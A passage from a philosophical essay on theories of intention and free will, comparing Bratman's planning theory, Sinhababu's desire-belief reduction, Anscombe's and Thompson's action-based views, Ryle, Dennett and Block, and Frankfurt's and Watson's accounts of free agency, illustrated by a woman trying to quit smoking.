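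This proposal has trouble with equal options, such as the two packs of gum, and with Ana's lapse on Thursday, when she intended to buy cigarettes while thinking that she ought not to. Davidson replied that a person can judge that all the considerations she has in mind favour walking on, and still judge outright that going in is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have accepted this, because it seems possible to act against the outright judgement too. Ana might say without reservation, as she pays, that buying the cigarettes is the worse thing to do.

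Davidson also compared a present intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, and said it need not be anything like a resolve or commitment. If so, Ana's intention on Sunday gives her no reason not to reconsider what seems desirable when she is outside the shop on Monday. Michael Bratman thought this left out the main point of having intentions.

### Bratman on plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that intention is a state of mind in its own right, as belief and desire are, and that no combination of those two is equivalent to it. People cannot leave every decision until the moment of action. Bratman describes them as planning creatures, who decide in advance so that they can coordinate what they do on different days and with other people. On his view, an intention is typically part of such a plan.

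Suppose Ana intends to visit her sister on Friday evening. Bratman (1987) identified three features of such an intention. First, it controls conduct. When Friday comes, she will go unless something stops her or she changes her mind. If she only wanted to go more than anything else, she might still be deciding on Friday whether to go. Second, the intention has inertia, meaning she tends not to reconsider it without new information. Third, it leads to further reasoning, because she now has to find a train. People usually start with partial plans and fill in the details as the time approaches.

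Once she has decided on her sister's, she also stops seriously considering the cinema. She can rationally want to do both while knowing that she cannot, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Bratman thinks that a person's intentions should fit together into one plan that she could carry out if her beliefs were true. His justification is practical, since a plan that cannot succeed given her beliefs is of little use for coordinating anything. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* reports that Bratman counts such requirements as part of what plans are, so someone who ignores them shows herself incompetent at working out what to do.

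None of this requires a faculty of will, since Ana can arrive at such an intention by ordinary deliberation.

The requirements have drawn more criticism than the three facts. If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, a foolish act could become sensible just because someone had decided on it. Bratman therefore denied that intentions work by adding reasons, and argued that people who habitually stick to their plans and keep them consistent do better in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty that these benefits might justify acquiring the habit without making it rational to follow it when doing so leads to a worse result. Bratman later added that consistent plans are part of governing one's own life, which is valuable in itself. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think there are no special requirements of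 this kind, only the ordinary reasons for and against each action. If they are right, Bratman loses one of his clearest contrasts between intention and desire, though people might still treat their plans as he describes.

### Resolutions

Ana decided on Sunday not to smoke, partly because she expected to be tempted. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), calls this kind of intention a resolution, unlike her intention to catch Friday's train, which she doesn't expect to be tempted to abandon. People form resolutions to hold out against desires they expect to have later, so a resolution that gave way whenever those desires arrived would be useless.

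Holton uses this idea to separate weakness of will, which he defines as giving up a resolution too readily, from acting against one's better judgement. On Thursday Ana did both. But suppose that outside the shop she had persuaded herself that one packet would do no harm. She would then have acted in line with her judgement when she went in, and most people would still call her weak. Holton calls such a change a judgement shift. It is awkward for Davidson's later account, which equates Ana's intention with her latest outright judgement, because on that account her intention changed when her judgement did.

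A resolution can also be too firm. If Ana saw her sister collapse inside the tobacconist's, a resolution never to enter the place should not stop her from going in. So Holton needs to distinguish reconsidering because of a craving from reconsidering because something important has happened. The two are easy to tell apart in this case, but someone with a craving can easily find new considerations that seem important.

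Holton goes further than Bratman in that he thinks keeping a resolution takes willpower, a capacity that people exercise with effort and that is distinct from their desires and intentions. This comes close to bringing back a separate faculty, though one with a much narrower role than Scotus gave the will.

### Sinhababu's reduction

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that critics abandoned the older view too soon, because its defenders had made too little use of what desires do. On his account, a person intends that something be the case if there is some behaviour and some situation for which three conditions hold:

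1. She desires that it be the case.
2. She believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour, in that situation, would make what she desires more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would, without further practical reasoning, produce motivational force that caused her to begin the behaviour.

Ana wants to quit smoking. She believes that she will pass the shop, and that walking past it will make her more likely to quit. If she believed she was at the shop, this desire and belief would cause her to walk past. On this account, she therefore intends to quit. Strictly, her intention is the desire, which counts as an intention only because she also has that belief and the two together would move her to act.

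The third condition excludes desires that are outweighed by stronger ones. Davidson's wish to go to London would not have caused him to set out, because other desires were stronger, so it was not an intention. The condition also excludes someone who has a desire and a relevant belief but has not yet connected them. The second condition requires only a belief that the behaviour would help, so a basketball player who throws from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends to score, even though he knows that such shots rarely go in.

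Motivational force has a simple definition:

*motivational force = strength of the desire × rise in the probability that it will be satisfied*

When desires conflict, the person begins the behaviour with the greater force behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's desire to quit smoking has a strength of 50. She thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of quitting if she walks past tonight and a 20 per cent chance if she goes in, so walking past raises her chance by 20 percentage points. Her desire for a cigarette this evening has a strength of only 10, but going in would raise her chance of having one from 10 per cent to 90 per cent.

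| Desire and behaviour | Strength | Rise in probability | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be rid of smoking, by walking past | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| To have a cigarette, by going in, before she sees the display | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| To have a cigarette, by going in, once she sees the display | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |

When Ana reaches the corner, the force behind walking past is 10 and the force behind going in is 8. Then she sees the cigarettes. Sinhababu holds that a vivid image of something desired, whether sensory or imagined, strengthens the desire. If the display raises the strength of her desire for a cigarette from 10 to 15, the force behind going in rises to 12, and she goes in. Any strength above 12.5 would have been enough. She already knew what was in the window, so she has learned nothing and none of her probabilities has changed.

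Sinhababu gives the example of Susie, who has thought things through and intends to leave Robert tonight. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. When she sees his eyes, she may still change her mind and tell herself that he is worth it, even though he steals her money for cocaine.

Images can also help Ana walk past. Suppose she pictures telling her sister that she has lasted a month, and this raises the strength of her desire to stop from 50 to 65. Walking past then has a force of 13 and is again the stronger option. The account can therefore describe how she walked past on Monday, when her craving was at its height, without appealing to an effort of will or a special state of commitment.

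The account's implications for Sunday are less clear. The third condition concerns what Ana would do if she believed she was at the shop, and the answer depends on which strengths of desire we use. With the strengths she has on Sunday, at home on the sofa, she would walk past, so she intends to. With the strengths she would have in front of the display, she would go in, so she never intended to walk past. This second answer would repeat Hobbes's mistake of treating a broken decision as a mere inclination. Sinhababu evidently needs the strengths she has on the sofa, because he says that Susie really does intend to leave. But it is hard to suppose that Ana believes she is at the shop while leaving out what that belief would do to her craving. He admits in a note that he does not know how to rephrase the condition to avoid a problem of this general kind. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen 2019),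 a thesis that defends the reduction against several older objections, also criticises its reliance on a counterfactual condition.

### How the reduction explains Bratman's three facts

Sinhababu thinks control of conduct is the easiest of the facts to explain, because desires are best known for moving people to act. Bratman objected that even a predominant desire to go to the library at noon does not guarantee that a person will go, since they might still be deliberating at noon. Sinhababu replies that this objection applies to a desire by itself, and that a desire combined with a belief about means is enough to motivate action.

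The weak point is the phrase "without further practical reasoning" in the third condition. It excludes anyone who would still deliberate, so the matter must already be settled for the person who intends. Bratman could say that being settled is what he had in mind. Sinhababu could reply that a settled desire is still a desire, but this assumes that deciding only rearranges existing desires and beliefs, which is what the two disagree about.

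Sinhababu divides the inertia of intentions into two phenomena. One is that people do not keep reconsidering what they have decided. He thinks this needs little explanation, because people do not keep reconsidering their beliefs either, and that we should instead explain why they sometimes do reconsider. Michael Ridge had earlier proposed that an intention includes a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that such a desire would make people watch their own minds for signs of deliberation, when usually they just stop deliberating.

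This seems right about Friday's train. It fits Ana outside the tobacconist's less well, because her craving constantly prompts her to reconsider, and we want to know why she does not give in. On Sinhababu's account, she can hold out only while she is more strongly motivated to walk past than to give in. Holton would allow that she might hold out by refusing to reconsider, even if her craving were strong enough to win if she did reconsider.

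Sinhababu claims that his view has an advantage because it can explain why some intentions last longer than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies may give up after one, because hunger fades as the stomach fills. The politician Nancy Pelosi kept her intention to establish universal health care through many setbacks, because nothing similar weakened her desire. I think the pattern is real, but Bratman can accept it too.

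 A plan's resistance to reconsideration has limits, and a desire that grows quickly will exceed them sooner.

The other phenomenon is that one intention rules out others. Sinhababu explains this by beliefs about the future. People who intend to do something normally believe that they will do it, because their desire draws their attention to the action they are about to take. A man who believes that he will be in the library at noon does not plan to be elsewhere at noon, just as someone who believes that he will not be Pope cannot intend to issue a papal bull. Occasionally someone intends both to watch a film until eight and to be at a restaurant at seven. Sinhababu says that such a person has inconsistent beliefs, and that inconsistent intentions are rare for the same reasons as inconsistent beliefs.

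But Sinhababu also allows people to intend what they do not believe they will achieve. Suppose Ana has failed to stop twice before and gives herself one chance in three. She still meets his conditions for intending to stop, but she does not believe she will, so no such belief rules out a plan to buy a carton at the airport next month. Sinhababu can reply that her desire to stop motivates her not to buy the carton, because buying it would lower her chances. That may well explain why she makes no such plan, but not why planning both to stop and to stock up would be irrational when merely wanting both is not. He says he is not offering a theory of rational action, so he may leave that question to others, but this irrationality was a large part of Bratman's case.

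On planning, Sinhababu follows David Hume in holding that a desire makes people look for ways to satisfy it. Someone may know everything he needs to work out how to enter his house without a key, but not do so until he is locked out. In the same way, Ana's desire to stop smoking leads her to think of nicotine gum and a different way home.

Ana's craving also prompts further reasoning, since it makes her notice tobacconists and count her change. So this does not by itself distinguish an intention from an outweighed desire. Bratman's more specific point is that Ana treats stopping as fixed when she plans other things. She takes cigarettes out of her monthly budget and does not put them back each time she craves one. Sinhababu would have to explain this by her belief that she will stop, which again raises the problem of the smoker who doubts they will stop.

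### Choosing one's reasons

Kieran Setiya raised a different objection to reducing intention to desire and belief. Someone may see several reasons to write a book, such as ambition and personal satisfaction, and he seems able to choose which of them to act on. If his reasons consist of desires and beliefs, this is puzzling, because people cannot simply choose what to desire or believe.

Sinhababu appeals to desires about which desire to act on. Suppose Ana wants to stop for the sake of her health and also to win a bet with a colleague she dislikes, but would prefer to stop only for her health. If that preference is strong enough, it can block any decision that she thinks comes from the bet, until her concern for her health moves her by itself. This also requires enough concern for her health and accurate knowledge of her own motives. People who sincerely want not to act from racist or sexist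 attitudes may still act from them because they do not recognise what is moving them.

He argues that this also explains why the choice has limits. In his example, a kind, rich, old king proposes to Jane, who is poor. She would like to marry him for his kindness alone, but she knows she would have turned down an equally kind commoner, so kindness cannot be her only reason, however much she wishes it were. The example is convincing, and it counts against any view that people are free to pick whichever reason they like.

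His account of the blocking is less convincing. He defined motivational force as favouring or opposing a behaviour, and here both desires favour the same behaviour. Suppose Ana's health contributes a force of 10 towards walking past the shop and the bet contributes 4. An opposing force of 6 would leave 8 in favour, but the arithmetic does not determine which desire the 8 comes from. To cancel only the bet's contribution, her preference would have to affect how the walking comes about, which the formula does not cover.

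### Cases and observations that could decide

The theories disagree about some cases, but these cases do not show which theory is right. Bratman describes a skilled player who plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked, and he knows that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. Bratman says that intending to hit both would be irrational and that the player is not irrational, so he does not intend to hit either target, only to try. On Sinhababu's conditions, the player seems to intend to hit each target, since he wants to, thinks that aiming will help, and is already aiming.

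Observing the player would not settle this, because both sides can agree about what he wants, believes and does. The disagreement is partly about which states to call intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third option, on which he does intend to hit both, but other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency. Hugh McCann complained that Bratman's answer multiplies states resembling intentions.

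Young children may be a better case. David Charles (1989) says in *Intention* that, according to common sense, small children and certain animals want things, hold beliefs and act on purpose without ever forming an intention. If a two-year-old wants a biscuit and would climb on a chair to get it as soon as her father left the room, she could meet all of Sinhababu's conditions. Bratman would also ask whether she can stick to a plan and fit other plans around it. If that ability develops separately, and some children lack it despite having desires, beliefs and attention like those of children who have it, that would be evidence that intention is a distinct state.

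A direct test would compare people who have decided with people who have not. It could use two groups of smokers who want to stop equally strongly and have the same beliefs about their chances, but only one group would have decided to stop. Both groups would then see the display. If the numbers in the table applied to every smoker, Sinhababu's formula would predict that they all go in, by 12 to 10. If those who had decided regularly walked past, something other than the listed desires and beliefs would be influencing their behavior. Experiments in which people form specific if-then plans come fairly close to this design.

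The result would not be conclusive. Deciding might strengthen the desire to stop, or create a new desire not to let oneself down, and an extra force of slightly more than 2 would be enough to reverse the outcome. Sinhababu could fairly appeal to such a desire if there were independent signs of it, such as the smokers thinking about keeping their word or feeling ashamed at the prospect of breaking it. If he inferred the extra desire only from their walking past, he would be open to Reid's complaint that "the strongest desire" just means the one that wins. He would also lose the simplicity he considers his account's main attraction.

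Even a favourable result would support the reduction only for human beings. Sinhababu claims that a suitably placed desire and belief are sufficient for an intention in any creature, and that all human intentions consist of them, but not that every possible intention must. He grants that people could follow Bratman's theory to build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made up of desires and beliefs, and he can imagine aliens and angels with still other kinds of intention. Showing that an artificial intelligence had no desires would therefore not show that it had no intentions.

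## Intention as something found in conduct

Bratman and Sinhababu both think an intention is a mental state that helps to produce action, though they disagree about what kind of state it is. Several philosophers reject this starting point. They think we find out what intention is by looking at what people do, how they explain their actions and how those actions fit their circumstances.

### Anscombe's question "why?"

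Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, quotes her explanation that in this sense a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If a friend asks Ana why she is crossing the road, she says "to keep away from that shop". If he asks why she is scuffing her shoe, she says "I didn't know I was", and the question does not apply. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also does not apply if she knows what she is doing only because she noticed it, or can only guess at what is causing it. If she answers "No particular reason", the question still applies, because she allows that she might have had one.

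Some answers to "Why?" give a cause that is not a reason. If a noise startles Ana and she knocks a cup off the table, she can say at once why it happened, but she did not do it on purpose. Anscombe called this mental causality and used further tests to exclude it. She also saw that an account could become circular if it explained intentional action in terms of reasons for acting and then explained those reasons in terms of intentional action.

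In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moving his arm up and down is also working a pump, supplying a house with poisoned water, and poisoning the people inside. Each description gives the reason for what he is doing under the previous one. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions to nested dolls and remarks that in such an action "the why is the what".

Anscombe concluded that we do not mention any extra feature of an action when we call it intentional. Millgram reconstructs one of her arguments with the example of a cook who chops vegetables on a soapy board. The cook is making a salad intentionally and getting soap into it unintentionally. If the intention were a separate item added to the movements, it would have to pick out the description "making a salad" and not "getting soap into the salad". But a separate item could pick out any description, so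 the chopping might turn out to be enlisting in the army.

Millgram thinks this argument wouldn't persuade Bratman, and rightly so. Bratman's plans guide what people do, and a plan to enlist could hardly guide anyone's chopping. Millgram finds Anscombe's positive idea more promising. She holds that an intention is the form of an action, meaning the way its parts serve one another. Mental states may produce this order, but he doubts that philosophers need to care about the mechanism. They would, however, if someone could have an intention without any such order in what she was doing.

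People can usually say what they are doing without watching themselves, but their word does not always settle the matter. Anscombe imagined the man at the pump saying that he did not care about the poison and was only doing his job. If that is true, by her test he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the poisoning as intentional but unintended, since he knows about it and carries on. Either way, he cannot make his claim true by saying it to himself. If he brought the poison with him, we need not believe that he only meant to pump.

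### Thompson on being under way

Michael Thompson applies a similar idea to intentions for the future. Someone can be crossing a road even if a car hits her as she steps off the kerb. Similarly, Ana can be giving up smoking on Sunday night, though she has hardly begun and will lapse on Thursday. Thompson thinks her intention to give up is her being in the process of giving up. He denies that it is a mental state, because a state is static, while an action under way is heading towards completion. At noon on Tuesday, when her mind is on her work, she is still giving up smoking, just as a builder eating his lunch is still building a house.

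The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main arguments for this view. One starts from the fact that people intend *to do* things, whereas they believe *that* something is so. "I intend to go home" is hard to rephrase with "that" without losing either the idea that the speaker gets home or the idea that the speaker brings this about. We should expect this if intending is being on the way to doing something. Someone who thinks intentions are mental states can reply that an intention is a state that guides what it represents, so it has to represent something a person can do.

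The other argument concerns explanation. We can say that Ana is crossing because she is avoiding the shop, or because she intends to avoid it, and the first seems to imply the second. Thompson can say that both explain her crossing by an action already in progress. But if Ana is crossing because the shop is open, then she is also crossing because she believes it is open, and belief is a mental state. If intention is not a mental state, it is puzzling that intention and belief combine so closely to explain what she does.

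In *Intention as action under development*, Russell (2018) similarly argues that an intention is an early stage of an action, much as a tadpole is an early stage of a frog. In *The Myth of a State of Intending* (2021), he argues that certain sub-actions do the coordinating that Bratman thought required a special state. For example, when Ana takes cigarettes out of her monthly budget, this could simply be part of giving up smoking.

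Sudden actions also challenge the idea that plans lie behind everything people do on purpose. *Disjunctivism about Intending* discusses someone who sees a ball fly past and grabs it. She does this intentionally but without a plan, and if her first reach fails, she may not try anything else. Bratman suggested that she might be following a general policy of protecting herself from flying objects. The paper's reply is that such a policy cannot explain a person's first catch. That seems right, though it leaves open whether a simpler mental state guides her hand.

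### Ryle on dispositions and Dennett on prediction

Gilbert Ryle, who used the regress argument against volitions, also gave a positive account of the mind. He thought that when we call a performance intelligent, we are describing the person's skills, habits and tendencies, not hidden causes. According to Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ryle denied that having a disposition means being in a particular state. On this view, a glass is brittle only in the sense that it breaks easily, and Ana's intention to stop smoking is just her disposition to refuse cigarettes and act in similar ways.

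Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a difficulty for all such accounts. Ana would refuse a cigarette only if she recognised it as one and had no stronger reason to accept it, such as keeping up a disguise. We therefore cannot list what she would do without mentioning her other beliefs and desires, and the same problem arises for each of those. Block considers this decisive against defining beliefs and desires by behaviour alone. A follower of Ryle could give up such definitions and describe all of Ana's attitudes together, as a pattern in what she would do. A second difficulty is that a disposition covers many possible occasions, whereas a person may do something on purpose once, out of character. Anscombe, who objected to Ryle's dispositional analyses, could ask about that single action.

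The American philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account on prediction. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A friend who knows that Ana has resolved to quit can predict, without knowing anything about her brain, that she will take the longer way home. Dennett held that a system we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs, desires and intentions.

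Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that intentions are more than useful fictions, though this account can make them sound that way. He held that a pattern is really present in some data if the data can be described in a way that is shorter than listing every item. Someone who could predict the path of every particle in Ana's body would still miss the pattern in her crossing the road, taking the bus and walking round the block, which is that all three keep her away from the tobacconist. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett accepted, however, that two different interpretations of a person might work equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

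According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most event-causal theorists think it is correct to attribute mental states to an agent only if the agent has the right internal states, with the right contents. People readily describe moving shapes in a film as if they wanted things, so the ease of describing something this way is little evidence that it has mental states. Dennett can answer that the intentional stance is justified only when it predicts what simpler descriptions would not.

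Anscombe's account, unlike Dennett's, also gives the agent a special way of knowing her own actions. Ana usually knows what she is doing without observing it, while Dennett's interpreter could predict her well even if she had no idea what she was doing.

### Intentions without any action

Suppose Ana intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. She does not need to prepare anything, and tonight she goes to bed as usual, so it is hard to see what action is already under way. Thompson can say that her progress may be so slight that it would be odd to mention it. George Wilson, who also denied that anyone has an intention without acting on it, suggested that the action may be as small as biding one's time or keeping track of opportunities.

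These replies make Thompson's view hard to refute, but they also weaken it. Buying flour for a cake is different from starting to bake it, and the criminal law may need a similar distinction between preparing a crime and attempting it. If making up her mind is enough to put Ana on the way to blinking, then something about her mind seems to make it true tonight that she is on the way.

Anscombe accepted that a person can form an intention and never act on it. She thought such cases mislead people into leaving a person's actions until last, when they should consider them first. On her account, "I'm going to blink at three" expresses an intention if we can ask "Why?" and get a reason, such as wanting to test a watch. This explains what Ana would say, though she may keep the intention to herself. Unspoken intentions are less of a problem for Ryle and Dennett, because a disposition can exist before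 anything triggers it, and we can predict the blink before it happens.

Negative and conditional intentions are also awkward for Thompson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples are intending not to be hit by a car on the way home and intending to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. If the radio is good, the person never reads, and it seems contrived to say that she was on the way to reading all along. Thompson could perhaps say that she was on the way to spending the evening pleasantly, but she could have been doing that without any intention to read. Conditions are no problem for Ryle, since every disposition is conditional, or for Bratman, since a plan can contain an "if" or a "not".

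### The wrong turn

A man intends to walk home by the shortest route, but has taken a wrong turn without noticing. If he is not on the way to walking home by the shortest route, he has an intention without being under way in the intended action. If he is, he is under way in something he can no longer do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what could explain the aim of his walking, if not the intention with which he walks.

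Anscombe compared a man buying things from a shopping list with a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he bought. The walker's mistake, like the shopper's, lies in what he does. But the shopper has an actual list, separate from his shopping, that sets the standard. It is natural to suppose that the walker has something similar in his mind.

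*Disjunctivism about Intending* suggests a way to avoid this. It holds that acting with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or trying to do it and failing, and that success and failure share no state of intention. The walker would therefore be failing to take the shortest way home, and we understand his failure by comparison with success.

This avoids saying that he is making progress towards the impossible. But suppose a neighbour walks beside him, having chosen the longer street for its view. They make the same movements, yet only the lost man is failing. The difference may lie partly in the past, since he looked up the shortest route. It also shows in what they would do next, because only he would turn back on seeing the street sign. Dennett can use this difference, since he would say the lost man has a false belief about where he is. Something about the walkers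 must still explain why they would react differently to the sign. This is a good reason to look inside them, though we might find a belief and a desire rather than a separate state of intending.

### Block's lookup table

Block designed his example to counter the view that intelligence is a capacity to behave in a certain way. He imagined programmers giving a machine a list of every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after every remark. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

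Block also gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but he doesn't have to understand it.

The table would be absurdly large. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

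(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

He also argues that a robot could work in the same way, with a table covering every series of sights and sounds it might encounter. Suppose such a robot took Ana's place. It would cross the road before the tobacconist's, say "to keep away from that shop" if asked why, and refuse a colleague's cigarette. It would have every disposition Ryle's account requires, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as Ana's. If the robot intends nothing, neither dispositions nor successful prediction is enough for intention.

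Dennett responded to an earlier version of Block's paper by adding the condition that a system must produce its sensible replies without its search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that this concedes the main point, since it judges a system partly by how it works inside. He also thought the condition was unclear. Some version of his machine might pass if a system only has to delay the exponential growth long enough to get through a conversation, but human beings might fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

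Anscombe and Thompson can say that the robot does not cross *in order to* avoid the shop, because crossing is only the next entry in its table. This is a good reply, but it makes the form of an action depend partly on what causes the movements, which an observer in the street cannot see.

Someone could also insist that the robot has intentions, and that we hesitate to say so only because nobody could ever build it. Even if Block is right, his conclusion is modest. He thinks that Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their internal processes were very different from ours, so long as these were not as crude as looking up answers. His machine is a reason to care about an agent's internal organisation, but it does not show that any part of that organisation is an intention.

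### Why an observer needs the setting

Movements alone rarely reveal what someone intends. Block points out that the same motions might be throwing if they had one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they had another. In practice we would look for a ball or some ants. Likewise, nobody could tell from a film of the pumping man's arm alone that he was poisoning a household. We would need to know about the pump, the pipe, the poison and the people in the house. All four approaches imply this, since reasons, actions under way, dispositions and rational predictions all concern what an agent does in particular circumstances.

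This does not yet show that the setting is part of the intention. A doctor may need to know where a patient has travelled to identify an infection that is entirely inside him. Anscombe and Thompson also argue from their view that an intention is the form of what a person is doing, since what he is doing depends on his surroundings. But suppose the pipe to the house is broken and the man at the pump doesn't know it. He moves and thinks exactly as before, and most people would say that he still intends to poison the people in the house, though he is no longer doing so.

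Defenders of Anscombe's approach can agree, and say that we understand his attempt only as a failed version of a real poisoning, which requires working pipes and people to drink the water. His intention would then depend on his having lived in a world where such things happen, even if it does not depend on whether this pipe works today. Someone who thinks intentions are mental states can reply that the man's past only gave him the idea of poisoning a house in this way, and that his intention is wholly in his mind.

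## Free will as acting from one's own values

Ana intentionally bought cigarettes on Thursday, but she may say afterwards that the craving got the better of her. Hobbes would reply that she acted freely, because she followed her strongest desire and nobody stopped her. Many later compatibilists found this too crude, because it implies that a kleptomaniac steals as freely as an ordinary thief. They tried to explain the difference by the relation between what moves an agent and what she values, without a separate power of will.

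### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the best-known proposal in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. By an agent's will he meant the desire that does move her to act, or would if she acted. On Monday Ana wanted a cigarette, wanted not to smoke, and wanted to act on the second desire. She did act on it, so she had the will she wanted.

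Frankfurt imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and fights it in every way he can think of, but always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. He therefore identifies with that desire and distances himself from the craving, and can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The second addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and thought that animals and very young children are wantons too. A wanton may reason well about how to get the drug, but never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. The third, the willing addict, is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

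On Frankfurt's view, none of the three addicts has free will, because none is free to have a different will. But the willing addict takes the drug "of his own free will", since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. Frankfurt thought this addict may therefore be responsible for taking it, even though he could not have done otherwise. In Timpe's terms, he lacks leeway but is the source of his action.

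Frankfurt distinguished freedom of the will from freedom of action, which is the ability to do what one wants. Someone who has lost her freedom of action without knowing it can still form her desires and decisions as freely as before. So if the tobacconist's door gets locked while Ana is around the corner, her will is still as free as it was.

Frankfurt also argued that a theory of free will should explain why people want it and why animals lack it. He complained that Roderick Chisholm's version of agent causation did neither, since it gave no reason to think that a man performs a miracle when he moves his hand but a rabbit doesn't when it moves its leg. A defender of agent causation could answer that only creatures who weigh reasons can cause actions in this special way. But then the weighing of reasons, rather than the special kind of causation, would explain the difference between the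 man and the rabbit.

### Why a higher-order desire should count for more

Ana's desire not to be moved by her craving is one more desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that adding such desires only increases the number of competing desires. Ana might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as a wanton is to his first-order ones. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

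Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He described a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to want this, he can properly say that the question does not arise, because his decisive commitment has settled it at every higher level. Watson called this reply arbitrary, because refusing to consider further questions does not explain why the desire is especially the man's own. Watson added that if commitment is what matters, the man could commit himself to working without forming any desire about his desires.

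Anyone who hopes to do without a separate will faces a further difficulty, because a commitment that is not itself a desire looks rather like the act of choice that believers in such a will had in mind. Frankfurt could say that being committed only means having no conflicting desires at the higher level, but thorough brainwashing could also leave someone without conflict.

Watson distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child without seeing anything good in doing so. More often, people see some good in what they desire, but desire it out of proportion to how much they value it. Ana thinks a cigarette would be pleasant but far less important than quitting, yet on Thursday her desire to smoke was stronger. "What she most wants" can therefore mean either what she desires most strongly or what she values most.

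Watson distinguished between an agent's valuational system, the considerations that lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered, and her motivational system, the considerations that actually move her. The two overlap, since valuing something involves wanting it, but they can diverge. A free agent has the capacity to turn her values into action, which someone acting under a compulsion lacks.

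Values have a claim to authority that higher-order desires lack. Ana can reject one of her values only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all, she would have no point of view from which to decide anything. Velleman sought something similar in answering the disappearing-agent argument with a motive that no agent could disown. But Watson's point applies to Ana's values as a whole. It does not show that any particular value is more truly hers than her craving, since she might reject any one of her values at some point.

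Watson took from Plato the idea that judging something good can itself motivate a person, independently of the appetites. This is close to what Aquinas called the will. But Watson does not add a separate act of choosing, so on his view Ana's judgement that she should walk on can move her past the shop without one.

### Caring without endorsing

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When slave hunters ask about Jim, Huck lies to protect him. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that Huck deserves praise, although he acts against his considered judgement. On Watson's account, his lie looks like a failure of free agency. Watson could reply that he did not count every attitude people acquire from their society as a value. For example, someone brought up to abhor divorce may still recoil from it after concluding that her own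 divorce would be justified. Huck, by contrast, still accepts what his society taught him about slavery.

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, uses the case to support a theory on which people are responsible for actions that express what they care about. Sripada treats caring as a combination of four dispositions: a person who cares about something is motivated to pursue it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, tends to judge it good, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. A desire can lack most of these. Ana would gladly take a pill that removed her craving for cigarettes, but taking one that stopped her caring about her sister would feel like a loss, even if she had some reason to take it.

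An action expresses a care if the care exerts enough motivational influence in favour of that action during the process that produces it. A care can cause an action without favouring it. In one of Sripada's examples, a father worries so much about his missing son that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. Caring about his son led him to take the aspirin but did not favour taking it, so the action does not express that care. The influence need not be conscious or deliberate. A film director who feels only jealousy when his son wins a prize expresses how much he cares about outshining everyone, whether or not he admits it.

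Sripada's theory concerns responsibility and does not require an ability to do otherwise, so it fits the sourcehood version of free will better than the leeway version. Like Frankfurt, Sripada holds that the willing addict is responsible. The theory also covers young children, who may comfort a crying parent out of care without being able to evaluate their own motives.

### Responsibility for acting against one's values

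These theories seem to excuse too much. If Ana is free only when she acts from her values, perhaps she was not responsible for buying cigarettes on Thursday. Most people would say she was, unless her craving was irresistible.

One possible reply relies on Watson's word "capacity". Perhaps Ana was able to act on her values on Thursday but did not, while the unwilling addict is unable to. This gives the right result, but the distinction between values and desires no longer explains it. Watson admitted in a note that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. We would need a separate account of what Ana was able to do.

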